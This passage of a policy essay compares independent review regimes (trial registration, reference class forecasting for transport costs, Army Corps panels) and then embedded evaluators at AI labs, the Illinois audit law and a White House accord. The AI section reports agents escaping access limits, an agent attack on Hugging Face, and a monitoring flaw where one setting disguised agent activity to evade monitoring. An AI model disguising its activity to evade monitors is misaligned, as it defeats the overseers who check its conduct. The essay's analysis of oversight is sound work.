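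The success rate also fell among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. Going by the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, roughly 7 of 14 such trials succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards. A change in what the trials measured therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, although about half the early trials measured something like blood pressure or artery width and only four of the later ones did.

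Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that happened around 2000, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. The 8% may also be unusually low, since 33 of the 120 very large trials (27.5%) in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* showed a significant benefit on the main outcome.

Registration is an easy correction to apply because anyone can compare the register with the published paper without permission. It doesn't stop a hospital press office from overstating the scope of the result. It also doesn't make a test demanding, since researchers can register a lenient one, like the test in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

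### Cost overruns, and whether promoters lie

A transport department can compare a proposed railway's budget with what similar railways ended up costing. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compares the final construction costs of 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion in total, with the estimates decision-makers had when they approved them, adjusted for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 28% across all projects, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

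They argued that honest mistakes should fall fairly evenly above and below the true cost. Their abstract concludes that underestimation "cannot be explained by error" and is best explained by lying. It omits a qualification they make in the article, where they do not claim to have "final proof" that lying is the main cause and say that establishing this would take interviews or surveys covering many projects.

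Honest mistakes can also produce overruns with no underruns to balance them. Suppose several tram lines would each cost £100 million, and honest estimators are equally likely to say £80 million, £100 million or £120 million. If the government approves only lines with estimates of £100 million or less, half of those it builds will run 25% over budget and the rest will finish exactly on budget.

Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) also doubt the psychological explanation. In *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, they argue that the evidence for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their own plans, rests on methodological artefacts. Projects also change after approval. A light-rail line in Los Angeles gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences, so its final cost covered more work than the original estimate did. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply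 that promoters leave such items out at first because cheaper projects win approval more easily, which could also be true of the Los Angeles line.

### Reference class forecasting

The remedy that Flyvbjerg advocated replaces the promoter's judgement with the outcomes of finished projects. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues that it therefore helps whether the promoter is optimistic or lying. A lying promoter won't volunteer to use it, however, so whoever controls the money has to require it. From 2004, British local authorities seeking central funds for transport projects had to apply it to their cost estimates.

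In reference class forecasting, the forecaster collects similar finished projects, works out how often they overran and by how much, and places the new project in that distribution. The result is an uplift, a percentage to add to the estimate. The size of the uplift depends on how much risk of an overrun the funder will accept.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the first use of the British uplifts, on a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter, a company that the city council owned, estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, making about £320 million. A committee of the Scottish Parliament hired the engineering firm Arup to check the figures. Arup thought the promoter had prepared them rigorously, but they still looked low beside other projects. Half of the 46 rail projects in the reference class had overrun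 by 40% or less, and 80% of them by 57% or less:

£255 million × 1.40 = £357 million, for an even chance of staying within budget

£255 million × 1.57 = £400 million, for an 80% chance

The promoter's 25% allowance therefore gave the project less than an even chance of staying within budget. Showing funders two cost figures with the odds of each prevents promoters from leaving out caveats as well as from choosing convenient assumptions, because funders can't mistake either figure for the final cost.

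The result depends on which projects are in the reference class. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) drew on far more data, and applying its figures to the same £255 million gives a different result.

| Reference class | Even chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 46 rail projects, used in 2004 | £357 million | £400 million |
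| 355 rail projects, from the 2020 update | £303 million | £408 million |
| The 18 British projects among those 355 | £286 million | £428 million |

On the later data, the promoter's £320 million would have had a slightly better than even chance of being enough. The budgets needed for an 80% chance hardly change, at least between the two larger classes, so the method was more reliable as a warning about bad outcomes than as a forecast of the likely cost. A promoter who could choose the reference class could pick one that gave the desired forecast. Promoters may also argue for a lower estimate because their project is better managed than the rest. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) says that any such reduction should have to pass a critical test of objectivity.

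### Whether the uplifts worked

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average British overrun was 38% before the reform and 5% after it. The two groups differ, since the first figure comes from an earlier study of 50 large public procurements of various kinds and the second from 39 transport projects. Park could include only completed projects, so the worst failures may be missing.

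The budgets in the second group also include the uplift, so smaller overruns don't mean the railways cost less. If a railway will cost £140 million regardless of the forecast, raising its budget from £100 million to £140 million cuts the overrun from 40% to zero without saving any money. The uplift is still useful, because the people approving the railway now know roughly what it will cost.

Park's comparison with the United States is a better test. British officials aimed for 50% of projects to finish within budget, and 62% did. American officials, who did not use the method, aimed for 70%, but only 53% of their 68 projects did. The Wilson interval for the British figure is about 46% to 75%, which is consistent with the target but doesn't show that Britain beat it. The American interval, about 41% to 64%, is below the target. The British forecasts were therefore probably more accurate about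 the odds of staying within budget, although one project still cost 176% more than its budget.

Uplifts may create new problems. Planners who know that a funder will raise their estimates can start lower, and contractors tend to spend a generous budget once it exists. According to Park, the Department for Transport applied the method only to costs, which left promoters free to exaggerate the benefits. The department's 2020 update found that the benefits of rail projects fell short of forecasts by 25% on average. *HS2*, the Institute for Government's review of Britain's high-speed rail project, describes optimism bias as "a perennial problem".

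### Outside panels for the Army Corps of Engineers

The Corps' dispute over the Mississippi locks was about benefits, so an uplift on construction costs would not have corrected the value of N. The economists lacked somebody outside the chain of command who could examine the model and make the Corps respond. Congress argued for years about requiring such reviews. Government Executive's *House panel backs independent review of Army Corps projects* (2003) reported that disagreement over the issue had caused the previous year's bill to fail, and that opponents thought reviews would cost too much and give people a way to delay projects.

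A National Academies panel considered who should run the reviews. It thought professional engineering societies were too distant from the Corps to supervise them properly, and that the White House budget office was unsuitable because it helps set budgets. It preferred an office closer to the Corps, such as that of the Army's civilian head of public works. That would bring the reviewers closer to the information but also to the people they were reviewing.

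The 2007 act that authorised the longer locks also required outside panels to review certain studies. The rules are now in the U.S. Code section *Independent peer review*, under which experts examine the Corps' methods, models and analyses. As amended in 2014, the section requires a review when a project will cost more than $200 million, when the governor of an affected state asks for one, or when the Corps' own commander judges the study controversial. The commander may exempt some projects above $200 million.

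The group that runs a panel must be an independent non-profit and, under the U.S. Code, may not carry out federal water projects or campaign for or against them. According to PolicyRisk, the federal government pays for each panel, normally up to $500,000. The panel reports to the Corps' commander, who must publish the report and the Corps' response, so readers can easily check whether someone later misreads the report.

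GAO reviewed the system in 2012, after 49 studies had gone through it. The Corps had adopted most of the panels' recommendations, but the reviews rarely changed which project it chose, because it had usually settled on a plan by the time a panel saw the study. It could then fix its reasoning without reconsidering the plan. GAO also found that the Corps didn't record which reviews it had held because of the 2007 law, so it was hard to tell what the law had achieved.

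A later GAO review of eight flood-control studies, summarised in HSToday's *GAO calls for more transparency on evaluations of flood risk management projects*, found that their economic analyses generally followed good practice. But most of the studies did not discuss the implications of the main limitations in their models and data. Eight studies are a small sample, but they suggest that a decade of outside review had not stopped studies from leaving out important qualifications.

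### Evaluators inside AI companies

A panel that reads a finished study depends on what its authors included. Outside testers of AI models are similarly limited, because they usually reach a model through an external connection and never see how the company uses it internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing evaluators in the company's offices, with access similar to that of employees who do the same kind of work.

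The evaluators would first check whether the company's monitoring catches harmful behaviour by its own AI agents, whether agents can get past the limits on their access, and whether models remain aligned (reliably doing what their developers intend) during training and use. They could inspect live systems, interview staff and read incident reports. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to give a reason.

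The proposal is mainly meant for cases where someone blocks a correction. Evaluators would take concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Later, they could take serious unresolved concerns to a government body. A scientist in Woodruff's position, whose director preferred that he not send his letters, would at least have had someone else to take his concerns to.

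The evaluators would also publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact a narrow class of sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. They could use these reports to correct misreadings, but they might have to wait up to three months after a company misquoted them at a product launch, so they would also need the right to reply immediately.

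One safeguard the paper suggests for companies, a possible contractual right to withdraw before the evaluators publish, could undo much of this. A company could allow good reports to be published and withdraw before bad ones were. Readers would then have to treat silence as bad news, which many players in Jin and colleagues' experiment failed to do.

Two trials show that access can reveal things an outsider would miss. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. Changing a single setting disguised where an agent's activity came from and made it much less likely to be monitored. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's systems. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days in the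 office but spent six, and the AI tools they used to read the records cost about $400,000 in computing credits. Even so, they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

Both visits came before the companies' public promises. In September, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues describe Anthropic's commitment as an ongoing arrangement, but they report no assessment that either company had completed under the new promises. By their description, the promises cover access but don't specify who pays.

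Even a full assessment of the three subjects would miss much of the overreach in claims made to investors and governments. It would not cover Anthropic's claim that its use of Claude compounds its gains, or a market estimate in a prospectus. Evaluators with access to staff and records could examine Anthropic's claim fairly easily, but their contract would have to include it.

### Illinois's audit law and the White House accord

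Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that when access is voluntary, a company that admits evaluators risks embarrassment and lawsuits, while a rival that refuses them avoids both. A law that covers every large developer removes that disadvantage, and with it one version of the rival comparison.

Illinois has passed such a law, SB 315. It requires each large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the law. The developer presumably pays the auditor it hires. If the developer boasts of passing, the auditor's freedom to contradict it, beyond whatever the law makes public, will probably depend on their contract.

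An audit of compliance is also limited because it can catch a company that ignores its own plan, but not one that follows a weak plan. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced AI, so an auditor who thought a plan inadequate would have few agreed standards to cite. If a company drops a promise from its plan, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, the next audit may check compliance only with the revised plan.

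The White House accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026 has less force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A board committee could give a worried employee somewhere to report concerns, but a signatory that found its auditor inconvenient could apparently replace the auditor or leave the accord.

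| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | Who publishes | Can the evaluator correct a misreading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered heart trial | The public funder, often with company help | The researchers, alongside a public register | Yes, and so can any reader |
| Arup's tram review | The Scottish Parliament, which hired Arup | Arup reported to a parliamentary committee | Yes, through that committee |
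| Corps panel | The federal government | The Corps | Yes, but often too late to change the project |
| Embedded assessment, as proposed | Not settled by the companies' promises | The evaluator, after limited redaction | Yes, at least every quarter |
| Illinois audit | Presumably the developer | Depends on the law and the contract | Depends on the contract |
| White House accord | Presumably each company | Presumably each company | Only if the company agrees |

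### Evaluators have interests too

An evaluator who works in a company's offices for months makes friends there and may hope for a job. American law bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work with a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues cite this rule mainly as a way to keep evaluators from carrying secrets to a developer's competitors. But an evaluator who hopes to join the developer itself also has a reason to go easy on it. METR faces a similar pressure because it needs an AI company to invite it back, whereas a nuclear inspector has a legal right to enter a plant.

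A weak review can also make a request look better than it would with no review. The paper lists a bare statement that an embedded assessment took place as one way to disclose it, but recommends a detailed report instead. A company could put such a statement in a funding announcement without misreporting anything, and readers would tend to assume that the evaluators had approved. This is Boswell's legitimising use, but it relies on the evaluators' reputation instead of the company's own. The Corps could likewise describe 49 studies as independently reviewed, although the reviewers had rarely changed its choice of project.

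Evaluators also have their own budgets. The 2020 update that endorsed reference class forecasting came from Oxford Global Projects, which holds Flyvbjerg's database and so benefits when governments use the method. The company did explain when the method fails, and the transport department commissioned a separate peer review of its work. AI evaluators have the same incentive, since Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand for embedded assessments to expand the organisations that carry them out. These evaluators can also argue for growth whatever they find, by saying that companies need more evaluators if they find flaws and that evaluators need deeper access if they find none.

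One precaution is to keep evaluators out of the request, as the Gulf War Air Power Survey did by making no specific recommendations. That would lose useful advice here, because the people who discover a monitoring flaw usually know best how to fix it. They could instead recommend the fix and let someone else decide how many evaluators to hire. One person found so much during METR's three weeks at Anthropic that there is good reason for a longer stay there, but this is weak evidence of how many evaluators the rest of the industry needs.
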